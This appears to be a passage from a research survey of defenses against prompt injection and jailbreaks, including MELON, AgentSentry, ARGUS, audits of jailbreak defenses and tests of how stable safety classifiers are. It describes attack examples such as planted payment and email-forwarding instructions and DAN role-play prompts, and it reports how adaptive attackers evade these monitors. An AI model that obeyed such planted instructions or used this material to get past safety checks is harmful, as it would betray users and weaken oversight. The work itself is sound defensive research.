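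Write $q$ for the user's request, $q_0$ for the neutral one, $m$ for the material and $f(q, m)$ for the agent's next action. The alarm goes off when

$$d(f(q, m), f(q_0, m)) < \tau.$$

Agreement is therefore the warning, as it was with STRIP.

### MELON's masked run

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, built a defense on this comparison. At each step, the original run uses the user's request and the full history. The masked run uses a neutral request and all tool outputs so far, joined into one block of text. MELON records the tool calls the masked run proposes but never carries them out.

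The neutral request tells the model to follow any instructions in the material and then summarize it. A planted instruction will then usually produce a tool call, while ordinary text will produce only a summary. Simply deleting the user's request worked less well, because the model could take the earlier tool outputs as examples and make up further calls in the same pattern.

The two runs may also follow a planted instruction at different times. The original run might finish part of the user's task first, whereas the masked run has nothing else to do. MELON therefore keeps a cache $H$ of all the calls that the masked run has proposed so far. It writes each call as a short text, converts the text into a vector $\phi$ with an embedding model, and stops the agent if a new call $c$ in the original run satisfies

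$$\max_{h \in H} \frac{\phi(c) \cdot \phi(h)}{\|\phi(c)\|\,\|\phi(h)\|} > 0.8.$$

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a supplier's email. The email lists delivery dates, but an attacker has added a line asking the reader to send $500 to a certain account. The masked run proposes that payment, and MELON stores the call in its cache. If the original run proposes the same payment, the similarity is 1 and MELON stops the agent before it sends the money. If the original run ignores the planted line and writes the summary, it makes no call to compare with the cached one, so the user gets the summary. MELON doesn't stop the agent every time the masked run proposes a call, because many planted instructions fail and stopping the agent would then only interrupt the user's task.

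If the user had also asked the agent to save the summary to a file, the original run might have saved the file first and tried to pay one step later. The payment would still be in the cache, so MELON would catch it.

### Attack success and completed tasks

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, Slack, travel and office work. It had 97 user tasks and 629 pairings of a user task with an attack. They planted instructions using four fixed templates, one of which made them look like an important message from the user. The table shows averages over the four templates, without and with MELON.

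| Model | Attack success | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% → 0.2% | 69.1% → 58.8% | 80.4% → 68.0% |
| o3-mini | 15.8% → 1.0% | 46.5% → 36.3% | 57.7% → 50.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.5% → 1.3% | 54.7% → 46.3% | 74.9% → 63.9% |

MELON stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agents completed fewer tasks. On GPT-4o, the loss was largest with the important-message template, where task completion fell from 54.1% without a defense to 32.9% with MELON, while attack success fell from 51.0% to 1.0%. An alarm ends the whole task, so the user gets no result even though the attack failed. Also repeating the user's request after every tool output raised completion to 52.5%, with attack success at 1.3%.

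The masked run roughly doubles the cost of model calls. It adds less to the waiting time because it can run in parallel with the original run.

The word "provable" in the paper's title refers to a version of the defense that averages the similarity over $n$ neutral requests. If harmless actions have a mean similarity of $\mu_B$ and the threshold is $\theta$, the chance of a false alarm is at most $\exp(-2n(\theta - \mu_B)^2)$. With 100 requests, a mean of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, the bound is about 0.0003. A similar bound applies to missed attacks.

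The bounds assume that the neutral requests give independent results and that the mean falls on the correct side of the threshold. If a legitimate task leads to the same action under almost any neutral request, adding requests makes a false alarm more likely. Unlike the patch certificates, the bounds don't guarantee that MELON will catch a specified type of attack.

### Comparing actions instead of words

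Tool calls are easier to compare than the free-text answers that JailGuard works with. When Zhu and colleagues compared the runs' complete outputs, including the text around the calls, attack success with the important-message template rose from 1.0% to 17.3%. The two runs often made the same malicious call but explained it differently, so the comparison missed the match. In contrast, changing the similarity threshold between 0.5 and 0.9 left attack success at about 1%.

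Comparing actions still requires choosing which details to compare. For emails, MELON compares only the recipients, because the message text would rarely be the same in two runs. For payments, it compares the recipient and the amount.

The check also can't detect an attack that needs no tool call. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that evaded MELON, and 48 worked through the agent's reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. In another ten, the agent used information it already had in the original run but called a tool to fetch it again in the masked run, so the calls didn't match. The remaining eight involved invented information or calls to tools that didn't exist.

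### Keeping the request and changing the material

A defender can also do the reverse and keep the user's request while weakening the material. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite what the tools returned. The model turns structured data into ordinary sentences, puts commands in the third person and weakens stated reasons for acting. For example, "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report ..."

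The agent then chooses its next action again, with the same request and the same record of its earlier actions. AttriGuard blocks the original tool call if it doesn't appear in this second run, so here too disagreement is the warning sign. If the second run calls the same tool with different arguments, a judge model decides whether the original call fits the user's task.

In tests by He and colleagues, no fixed attack succeeded, task completion fell by about 3%, and token use roughly doubled. They excluded tasks that give full control to untrusted text, which are the hardest for this kind of check. They also report that several leading defenses did much worse against adaptive attackers.

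Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, replace the yes-or-no comparison with a graded one. For a proposed action $Y$, they measure how much each part $X$ of the agent's context $C$ supports it:

$$\Delta_X = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X).$$

Suppose the agent proposes the $500 payment with probability 0.90. Without the user's request, the probability is 0.85, so the request's support is about 0.06. Without the email, the probability is 0.001, so the email's support is about 6.8. CausalArmor intervenes because the email supports the payment more than the request does. It cleans the email, hides the agent's earlier reasoning and has the agent choose again.

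To limit overhead, CausalArmor checks only actions with serious consequences, such as sending or writing something, and uses a smaller model to estimate the probabilities. Kim and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 0.29% on AgentDojo.

### AgentSentry's four replays

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines both changes. When a tool returns new material, the system can replay the agent's next decision under four conditions, pairing either the user's request or a neutral one with either the original material or a cleaned version. It doesn't carry out any of the replayed actions.

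The neutral request, called a probe, has the model check whether the material contains text meant to control the agent. If it does, the model quotes those passages and states what action they would lead to. AgentSentry makes the cleaned version by deleting only those passages, so each pair of replays isolates one influence.

| What stays the same | What changes | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
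| User's request | Original or cleaned material | Whether the agent's proposed action depends on the deleted passages |
| Neutral request | Original or cleaned material | Whether those passages caused the action that the probe found |
| Original material | User's or neutral request | Whether the proposed action depends on the request, much as in MELON |
| Cleaned material | User's or neutral request | Whether the proposed action still depends on the request after cleaning |

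AgentSentry raises an alarm if the agent's proposed action disappears in the first comparison and the action found by the probe disappears in the second. In the supplier example, the agent proposes the payment after reading the original email but writes the summary after reading the cleaned one. Under the neutral request, the payment also disappears once the planted line is removed. AgentSentry therefore deletes the line and lets the agent continue with the summary.

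Two further rules cover attacks that develop slowly. One checks for a trend across three successive tool returns, and the other checks whether a proposed action matches one the probe found earlier.

A recorded run shows why the extra comparisons help. A user asked the agent to schedule a lunch, and a calendar entry contained an instruction to read the user's unread email, forward it to the attacker and delete the sent message. The probe found this instruction at once. AgentSentry still let the agent look up a contact and create the event, because the agent also proposed both actions when the material had been cleaned. It intervened when the agent tried to read the email, and the agent still scheduled the lunch correctly. In the replay of the email step with the neutral request and original material, the agent had not proposed exactly the same call, so that comparison alone would have suggested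 that the user's request caused the call.

AgentDojo had grown to 949 attack cases by the time of these tests, and none succeeded against AgentSentry with any of the three models. With this many cases, the true success rate for such attacks could still be as high as 0.39%. Zhang and colleagues also tested MELON, CausalArmor and AttriGuard, and the table gives the results for GPT-4o.

| Defense | Attack success | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without an attack | False positive rate |
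|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 50.4% | 78.4% | 0% |
| MELON | 1.0% | 30.3% | 56.7% | 23.7% |
| CausalArmor | 12.2% | 55.9% | 71.1% | 57.7% |
| AttriGuard | 4.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% | 25.8% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 74.1% | 76.3% | 2.1% |

AgentSentry's false positive rate was 2.1% with GPT-4o, 4.1% with Qwen3-Max and 5.2% with GPT-3.5-turbo. Each rate comes from only 97 harmless tasks, so the GPT-4o figure represents two tasks.

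The older defenses did worse in these tests than in their own papers. Zhu and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 9.3% for MELON on GPT-4o, less than half the figure in this table. The attack sets differ, and for CausalArmor and AttriGuard the models do too, so the results aren't directly comparable. The team that ran the new tests also has a competing defense.

CausalArmor raises many false alarms, possibly because legitimate actions can depend on details in untrusted text. If a legitimate payment takes its amount and account number from a bill, the agent would be very unlikely to produce that exact call without the bill, so the bill will seem to influence the call more than the user's request does.

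Most of AgentSentry's advantage in completed tasks comes from continuing after an alarm. In a test of 560 attacks on office tasks with Qwen3-Max, the full system and a version that stopped at the alarm both blocked every attack, but the full system completed 92.3% of the user's tasks, compared with 55.4% for the version that stopped. When Zhang and colleagues turned off the cleaning step, attack success rose to 22.5%, because the original and cleaned material were then identical.

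The replays roughly double the resources needed for a task under attack. On harmless tasks, they multiplied token use by 2.5 and increased the average time from 17 to 38 seconds. AgentSentry was also less reliable in longer workflows, where a planted instruction might pass through the agent's memory or several documents before taking effect. In these workflows, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded, and AgentSentry intervened in 9 of 96 harmless runs.

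### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

The main objection to masking is that many legitimate requests require the agent to act on what it reads. In one of MELON's false alarms, a user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The bill gave instructions for a bank transfer to a certain account. The original and masked runs both followed those instructions, and MELON raised an alarm because their calls matched.

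Zhu and colleagues reply that all nine false alarms they found on GPT-4o involved users who asked the agent to follow outside instructions without checking them, which they consider a real security risk. This is persuasive for a to-do list on a web page, where anyone who can edit the page can give the agent orders, but less so for the bill. An agent has to get the account and amount from somewhere, and a defense that always blocks the payment does little for a user who wants it made.

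He et al. distinguish between full and partial delegation. In full delegation, a user might tell an agent to complete every task in a file, so an attacker who can edit the file can simply add a task. AttriGuard does not aim to stop such attacks. In partial delegation, a user might ask the agent to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English, or Bob if it isn't. The page legitimately determines which of them gets the email, but an email to Carol would be an attack that AttriGuard should stop.

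The wording of an instruction in a document can't settle whether the agent should follow it. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that says to send the completed report to an address. That sentence is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but only content to report if the user asked for a summary. A masked run discards the user's request, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

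*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. Its benchmark, AgentLure, has 40 tasks in which the request leaves important details open, such as "pay my latest electricity bill". Each task is combined with eight kinds of attack, written to fit the material. For example, an attacker might plant a note on the electricity bill requesting a second payment of the same amount, labelled a service charge. The masked run can propose both the real payment and the false one, so comparing it with the original run doesn't show which one to block.

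With GPT-4o-mini, MELON reduced attack success on AgentLure from 28.8% to 1.6%, the lowest rate among the nine defenses compared. But it blocked at least one action in 35.0% of the harmless runs, and the agent completed 65.0% of harmless tasks, down from 92.5%. Under attack, the agent completed 10.9% of the users' tasks, compared with 38.4% without a defense.

Masking can also miss attacks. A planted instruction may take effect only when the user's real request is present, and Chang and colleagues note that such an instruction stays inactive in the masked run.

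AgentSentry avoids part of the problem with honest tasks because its main comparison keeps the real request. Its probe is also meant to preserve factual details such as account numbers, so an ordinary bill should pass unchanged. This depends on the model correctly separating facts from commands, and Weng and colleagues didn't test AgentSentry.

### Auditing the evidence behind an action

ARGUS doesn't rerun the agent. It keeps a graph of everything the agent has read and done, with links showing what led to what, and audits each action that would change something, such as a payment. The audit has four parts:

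1. When new material arrives, a language model divides it into passages and labels each one as benign or anomalous. A passage is anomalous if it conflicts with the task or makes a claim that nothing earlier in the graph supports.
2. When the agent proposes an action, ARGUS traces each argument, such as the amount or the recipient, back to the passages it came from.
3. If any argument relies on an anomalous passage, ARGUS checks whether the benign passages alone would support the action.
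4. ARGUS checks that the action stays within limits that it drew from the user's request at the start.

ARGUS lets the electricity payment through because the real amount and account come from benign passages. It blocks the second transfer, for the service charge, because only the planted note supports it, and tells the agent what to verify before trying again. In the third check, a language model judges whether the action would still be justified without the suspicious passages. This resembles a comparison of views, but the model decides by reading the evidence, whereas AgentSentry has the agent choose again.

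On AgentLure, ARGUS reduced attack success to 3.8%, slightly above MELON's rate. It completed 87.5% of harmless tasks, blocked an action in 7.5% of harmless runs and used 1.24 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Labeling the passages was the most important part of the defense, and attack success rose to 25.0% when Weng and colleagues treated all the material as benign.

ARGUS can't verify that a document is genuine. If an attacker forges an entire invoice, the forgery is the only evidence of where to send the money, and the payment passes every check. Cleaning the text doesn't solve this either. In a test of attacks designed against AgentSentry, the two attacks that succeeded both presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact, so there was no command for the cleaning to remove. Weng and colleagues suggest adding signed records, checks on who issued a document, and comparisons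 with other records.

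## Tests with attacks the checks were not built for

Researchers usually test a check on attacks made to fool an undefended model. A stress test can use a type of attack that the check's designers did not have in mind, which shows whether transforming the input disrupts such attacks at all. It can also let the attacker adapt to the check, which shows how hard it is to make a normally fragile attack survive the transformation.

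### An audit with fluent jailbreaks

For their 2026 audit, Pratap and colleagues collected 100 jailbreaks, mostly from more than 40 public sources such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord. They ran them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The prompts were fluent text, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios, and nobody had tailored them to a particular defense.

The audit covered six defenses and produced 13,800 records. Four alter the prompt: SmoothLLM, Erase-and-Check, Self-Denoised Smoothing and Semantic Smoothing. The other two are a filter for statistically improbable text and a monitor that scores a conversation after every turn.

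Before looking at the data, Pratap and colleagues wrote down what each defense assumes about attacks and what the records should look like if that assumption is false.

| Defense | Assumption | Expected pattern if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Changing a few characters breaks the attack | Attacks succeed at least as often as with no defense, however many copies vote |
| Erase-and-Check | Deleting the end of the prompt exposes a plain harmful request | Success is the same however much the defense deletes, and all versions of a prompt get the same verdict |
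| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Masking words and filling the gaps removes the attack | The model rebuilds the attack from the words it can still see |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewording breaks the attack but keeps the meaning | Attacks succeed at least as often as with no defense, and the copies nearly all fail or nearly all succeed |

Writing down the predicted patterns in advance makes it harder to invent an explanation afterwards. It also helps distinguish a false assumption from a poor setting or a weak filter, since each would produce different results. Some predictions are more specific than others. Many kinds of failure would leave attack success at or above the undefended level, but few would give every version of every prompt the same verdict.

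The next table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-Denoised Smoothing | Semantic Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
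| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 10.66 | 16.00 |

None of the defenses changed the mean attack success rate by more than 2.67 percentage points in either direction. With the filter for improbable text, which the table leaves out, the mean was 11.53%. Counting that filter, attacks succeeded more often than with no defense in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defense.

The largest increase was with SmoothLLM on Phi-4, from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random typos leave the meaning of a jailbreak intact but disturb the wording the model learned to refuse. The increase is statistically significant on its own (p ≈ 0.03), but chance alone would produce one or two such results in 30 comparisons.

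Five of the 11 increases occurred with Erase-and-Check and the filter for improbable text. Both defenses only block a prompt or let it through, so neither should make a model answer a prompt it would otherwise refuse. Those five increases must have another cause, such as variation between runs or mistakes in judging the answers. One of the five increases is 11 points, so the same causes could account for much of the damage that the audit attributes to the other defenses.

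Self-Denoised Smoothing had the clearest single effect. It cut attack success on Granite from 56% to 28%, so the model did not always rebuild the attack.

### Prompts on which every version gets the same verdict

The Erase-and-Check records are the most direct evidence about disagreement as a signal. Pratap and colleagues deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt, starting from the end, and had a safety filter judge the shortened versions. Attack success was 13.16% at all three settings. In all 1,800 records, the filter gave every version of the prompt the same verdict, which was "safe" in 84.28% of records and "unsafe" in the rest.

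An alarm based on disagreement between these verdicts would therefore never have gone off. The largest deletions removed 198 tokens on average, but a role-play prompt sets up its characters and rules early, and the remaining text is still the same kind of text as the full prompt. When the filter flagged a prompt as dangerous, it flagged every version of it, so comparing the versions added no information.

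These records cover only 100 different prompts, each run on six models at three settings. The paper also counts 91 of the 283 "unsafe" records as jailbreaks that the defense missed, which seems inconsistent with Erase-and-Check's published rule of blocking a prompt if the filter flags even one version. The audit may have applied the rule differently, which would affect the attack success rates but not the absence of mixed verdicts.

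Yin and colleagues found similar results with DoubtProbe, which does raise an alarm when two versions differ. They tested it on 390 DAN ("do anything now") role-play prompts, which tell a model to act as a character without rules. These prompts succeeded 42.8% of the time with no defense and 42.3% with DoubtProbe's comparison alone, a difference of about two prompts. The requests in these prompts are explicit, so DoubtProbe's summary of them loses nothing.

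Adding the comparison to DoubtProbe's separate audit of the request lowered attack success on these prompts from 32.6% to 24.9%, or by about 30 prompts. The comparison stops only two prompts by itself, so it can't account for the whole drop. This supports the suspicion that the audit in the full system also uses the rebuilt request.

### Limits of the audit

With no defense in place, four of the six models refused all 100 jailbreaks, so all 80 successful attacks came from Phi-4 and Granite. A disagreement check had no successful attacks to detect on the other four models.

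Llama Guard 3 judged whether the answers were harmful, and three people checked a subset of its labels. According to *JailMeter* (2026), a study of such judges, Llama Guard often misses successful jailbreaks. Other judges label failed jailbreaks as successes. The language-model judge from the HarmBench benchmark found 81% of the successes in *JailMeter*'s test set, but only 53% of the answers it labeled as successes actually were. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also concludes that the choice of judge can change a study's findings. Errors this large make differences of two or three points between defenses unreliable.

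The audit also used a single collection of prompts and no ordinary harmless requests, so it gives no false positive rates for the four defenses that alter prompts. Three of these defenses take a vote among altered copies of the prompt, which can hide a split that would have set off an alarm. Pratap and colleagues report that the copies in Semantic Smoothing tended to agree with one another, as predicted, but don't say how many prompts produced a split.

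Refusing single prompts did not protect the models against attacks spread over several messages. In 6,000 four-turn conversations, attackers succeeded 42.1% of the time overall and 75.7% of the time against DeepSeek. The monitor flagged 12% of the successful attacks and 15% of the other conversations. A check that compares two versions of one message would face a similar difficulty, because each message can be harmless by itself.

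### Unfamiliar prompt injections

Two recent studies tested MELON, the check that reruns an agent with the user's request masked, on injections unlike the fixed templates in its original evaluation. Chang and colleagues wrote new cases to cover combinations of properties that existing benchmarks lack. Attacks succeeded in 17.5% of these cases with no defense and in 20% with MELON. All the reported rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so the difference is probably a single case. With CaMeL, a defense that tracks where data came from and limits what it can influence, attacks succeeded in 2.5% of cases, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, which uses a language model to clean the input, attacks succeeded in 7.5% of cases and the agent completed 90% of its tasks.

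*MINE* (2026) tested MELON on questions about documents that contained planted instructions, using attacks aimed at a different defense. MELON kept attack success low, but only by discarding the text the model needed to answer. Accuracy fell to 9.8% on one set of questions and 0.86% on another.

### Attackers who adapt

Five of the checks have published tests with attackers who knew something about the check or received feedback from it. Independent teams ran two of these tests. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked feature squeezing, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked MELON and 11 other defenses. The teams that designed the checks ran the remaining tests. JailGuard seems to have no published independent re-test.

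| Check | Tested by | What the attacker had | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | He and colleagues | Full knowledge | Found an undetected attack for every image tested |
| WaveGuard | Its designers | Full knowledge | AUROC of 0.11 to 0.45 for three transformations, 0.94 and 0.97 for two others |
| JailGuard | Its designers | Knowledge of how it picks sentences to alter | Detection fell by at most 6 points |
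| DoubtProbe | Its designers | Feedback on each attempt | 4%, 10% and 22% success for three attackers |
| MELON | Nasr and colleagues | No knowledge, then full knowledge | 76% success, then 95% |

Two of WaveGuard's transformations, the Mel spectrogram and the model of the vocal tract, worked best against an attacker with full knowledge. Hussain and colleagues first limited the attacker to a disturbance slightly louder than the background noise in a quiet room. Within that limit, no attack produced the attacker's exact phrase from the transformed audio, and at most 43% produced it from the raw audio. When they doubled the limit, the AUROC fell to 0.92 for the spectrogram and 0.77 for the vocal tract model. The two transformations failed only when the disturbances were about 30 and 27 times as large, respectively, as those needed to fool an undefended recognizer.

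The attacks on feature squeezing show that an adaptive attacker can reverse the signal. On CIFAR-10, the attack images had an average disagreement score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 for ordinary images, so flagging images above a threshold could not have separated the two groups. The result on MNIST's handwritten digits is less conclusive because the attack images averaged 0.209, which is below the threshold of 0.3076 that He and colleagues used but above the 0.0029 that Xu and colleagues set in their own detection experiments.

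DoubtProbe's and JailGuard's results look good partly because the attackers did not target the comparison. Yin and colleagues ran three general-purpose jailbreak methods against DoubtProbe and let them learn from its responses, but did not design an attack to survive the summary. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the attacker tried only to mislead JailGuard about which sentences to alter. Nobody has reported what happens when an attacker looks for prompts that get similar answers on every altered copy.

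MELON had done far better in earlier tests against fixed templates, where Zhu and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 1.3% with the same model, Llama-3.3-70B. Human participants in the tests by Nasr and colleagues also found 69 injections that worked.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that gets only six rounds to improve each injection and does not know which defense it faces. *ROPE* (2026) reports that this attacker succeeded against MELON roughly 5% to 17% of the time, depending on the model. The attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded more often, probably in large part because they deliberately set no tight limit on computing power.

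Adaptive tests run by a defense's own designers have a poor record. Hussain and colleagues mention an earlier audio detector that its designers had tested against adaptive attackers, but a later team fooled it every time. Ma and colleagues cite a 2020 paper in which Tramèr and others broke 13 defenses with their own adaptive evaluations. The two good results for WaveGuard deserve caution until another team tries to break it.

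### What raises the attacker's cost

An attacker who wants the output $t$ needs an input $x'$ that meets two conditions:

$$f(x') = t \quad \text{and} \quad d(f(x'), f(T(x'))) \le \tau.$$

An attack that must also make the model's outputs agree on the raw and transformed inputs is harder to find, but it can still exist. A proof can rule it out only if the transformation is certain to remove the attack, as when a mask covers the entire image patch that the attacker altered.

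MELON raises a warning when the original and masked runs agree, so an attacker needs an injection that works in the original run but fails in the masked one. Many injections do this by accident, which is how attackers who knew nothing about MELON reached 76%.

Defenders can try to make attacks harder with randomness, secrecy, more views, or transformations that are difficult to optimize through. The most encouraging evidence comes from speech and concerns particular transformations.

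Randomness keeps the attacker from knowing exactly which view the check will use. But an attacker can aim for an input that works on most of the possible views, and WaveGuard notes that researchers have done this with images. Neither WaveGuard's test nor JailGuard's shows how much randomness helps, because WaveGuard fixed the random numbers in its vocal tract model so that the attacker knew them, and JailGuard's attacker was not trying to beat its random edits.

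Keeping a defense secret helps somewhat. Attack success against MELON rose from 76% to 95% when attackers knew about it, and Hussain and colleagues found that attacks on an undefended speech recognizer did not carry over to a defended one. Much of the benefit disappears once attackers can see which attempts succeed. In tests by Ma and colleagues, PIGuard, a trained filter for prompt injections, stopped every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent. An attacker that saw only which attempts succeeded, and did not know PIGuard was there, reached a 28.0% success rate.

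More views help if an attack's survival on one view barely predicts its survival on the others. With enough such views, even an attack that is likely to survive any single one will probably fail on at least one. But an adaptive attacker works to make the attack survive them all, and for fluent jailbreaks the views are far from independent, as the identical verdicts in the Erase-and-Check records show.

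He et al. found that adding smoothing to color reduction gave little extra protection for images, measured by the size of the change an attacker had to make. On MNIST, the combination required changes 23% larger than color reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, their attacks on the combination made smaller changes than their attacks on color reduction alone, averaging 0.601 against 0.945. Adding a check can't reduce the smallest change needed to fool the system, so the search against color reduction alone had probably missed better attacks.

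Transformations that are hard to optimize through give the attacker less information about which small changes would help. Reducing the number of colors is one example, because a small change to a pixel often has no effect after rounding, but He and colleagues still defeated it on every image. WaveGuard's two resistant transformations held up even when Hussain and colleagues gave the attacker a version suited to optimization, so their resistance seems to come from what they discard. Both rebuild the sound from features that matter for hearing speech, so a disturbance that survives has to be large enough for a listener to notice.

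That advantage may not carry over to chat models. An attacker who hides a command in a recording has to keep the disturbance quiet, but someone writing a jailbreak has no such limit. Prompt injection falls in between, because a planted instruction has to fit into an email or web page without arousing suspicion.

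## How often safety classifiers change their verdict on harmless rewording

A disagreement check can raise false alarms because safety classifiers sometimes judge two harmless versions of a text differently. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example in which a guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", only 0.41, which counts as unsafe. The more often this happens, the weaker disagreement is as evidence of an attack.

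### Measuring the label flip rate

Researchers usually measure this instability in four steps:

1. Have a language model write several paraphrases of a text.
2. Discard the paraphrases that change the meaning.
3. Run the classifier on the original and on each remaining paraphrase.
4. Count the text if at least one paraphrase gets a different verdict.

The share of texts counted is the *label flip rate*. Writing $P(x)$ for the paraphrases of a text $x$, $f$ for the classifier's verdict and $n$ for the number of texts,

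$$\text{LFR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\mathbb{1}\{\text{some } x' \in P(x) \text{ has } f(x') \ne f(x)\}.$$

The share of inputs for which at least one paraphrase changes the verdict rises with the number of paraphrases, so flip rates from different studies are hard to compare. Measuring the share of pairs of wordings that get different verdicts avoids most of this problem. *PSF-Med* (2026), which tested medical image models on reworded questions, computed both measures for 500 questions and found a correlation of 0.94. The "at least one" rate is still the right measure for an alarm that reacts to any changed verdict, since such an alarm also goes off more often when there are more altered copies.

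The result also depends on how well the filter works. Pinneri and Louizos used one small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, both to write the paraphrases and to filter them. On sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs the filter accepted were close enough in meaning. Accepting only its most confident answers raised this to 92%, but the filter then rejected more than 90% of the real paraphrases.

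Some flips may be correct because the paraphrase changed the meaning. Llama Guard 3's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90 when a paraphrase turned "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access". The new sentence lets authorized visitors in.

### Flip rates by confidence

Pinneri and Louizos tested six guard models on responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hateful language. Each guard scores a response from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with 0.5 as the threshold between the two verdicts. The table shows how often the verdict flipped, grouped by the original response's score.

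| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (up to 0.25) | Ambiguous (0.25 to 0.75) | Confidently safe (0.75 and above) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

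When a guard classified a response as safe with high confidence, paraphrasing almost never changed its verdict. Verdicts changed often when scores were in the ambiguous range, where a small shift is enough to cross the decision boundary.

The high rates for confidently unsafe responses are harder to explain, but they may rest on few examples. For instance, Llama Guard 3 8B had a flip rate of 59.09% on responses it scored below 0.5, which 13 flips among 22 responses would give. Paraphrasing can also soften the tone. One response said that people with mental disabilities should be kept apart from society, and scored 0.26. A paraphrase that recommended the same thing "for their own protection" scored 0.87.

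If a system already blocks everything the guard classifies as unsafe, a disagreement alarm can help only with text the guard passes. Among responses the guard passed, meaning those that scored at least 0.5, between 0.5% and 4.3% had a paraphrase that changed the verdict. If the passed responses were all harmless, these percentages are the false positive rates of an alarm that uses the same paraphrases.

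When Pinneri and Louizos rewrote responses as legalese, melodrama, pirate talk or Shakespearean English, flip rates among responses the classifier had confidently rated safe rose to between 6.5% and 49.4%. Keeping paraphrases in an ordinary style should therefore reduce false alarms, although some backdoor triggers in *ParaFuzz* survived paraphrasing unless the style changed markedly.

### Newer guards and random variation

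A model can also change its verdict when it is given the same text twice. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* separates this variation from the effect of wording by comparing six ways of rewording users' requests with a placebo that altered only the spaces. The agent's actions stayed the same. For general-purpose models acting as guards, each rewording changed the verdict at most 1.4 percentage points more often than the placebo did. For four guards trained specifically to judge agents, the average excess was 1.3 to 3.5 points. Translation had a larger effect than English rewording.

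These rates are much lower than most of those Pinneri and Louizos found, but the tests differ. These rates count each rewording separately, and only the request was reworded, not the action the guard was judging. A guard's verdicts can also be stable for a bad reason, such as ignoring the request. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave exactly the same verdicts when the researchers withheld the user's request, so rewording the request could hardly have changed them.

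Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, kept the agent's behavior fixed and reworded the safety policy that a judge model applies. Three people checked that each type of rewording preserved the policy's meaning. Rewording changed up to 9.1% of the verdicts of four small commercial models, after subtracting the changes that occurred when the judge ran again with the same wording. Moving an exception from the middle of a rule to a separate section at the start usually caused the most changes. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, changed its verdicts no more often after rewording than when it ran again with the same wording.

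Ambiguous cases accounted for only part of this instability. Between 18% and 43% of observed flips occurred on clear cases when the policy was reworded without changing its meaning. Half of the cases from the main dataset were ambiguous by design, compared with about 10% in the full dataset, so clear cases would probably account for a larger share of flips in an ordinary mixture.

### Adding harmless documents

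Many chat systems look up documents related to a user's question and add them to the prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this changes a safety classifier's verdict. It compares the verdicts of five classifiers on 6,795 harmful queries, with and without the five most relevant Wikipedia passages added to each query. The passages don't make a harmful request any safer, so the verdict should stay the same.

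On average, the guards changed 10.9% of their verdicts on queries, with individual guards ranging from 3% to 24%. In 72% of these flips, a guard that had correctly flagged the query passed it after the rewording. When the guards judged a chat model's response instead, they changed 8.4% of their verdicts. She and colleagues inspected 150 of those flips by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

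Length and relevance don't explain most of the effect. For most guards, one document caused nearly as many flips as ten, and random documents caused many flips too. Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced flips slightly, but for four of the five guards it increased the share of query flips that were for the worse.

The guards were just as unstable on harmless queries, changing about 14% of their verdicts on 1,569 that only sound dangerous. Only a third of these changes made a correct verdict wrong, because the added passages mostly turned a mistaken "unsafe" into "safe". The added text seems to push the guards toward "safe" whether or not the query is harmful.

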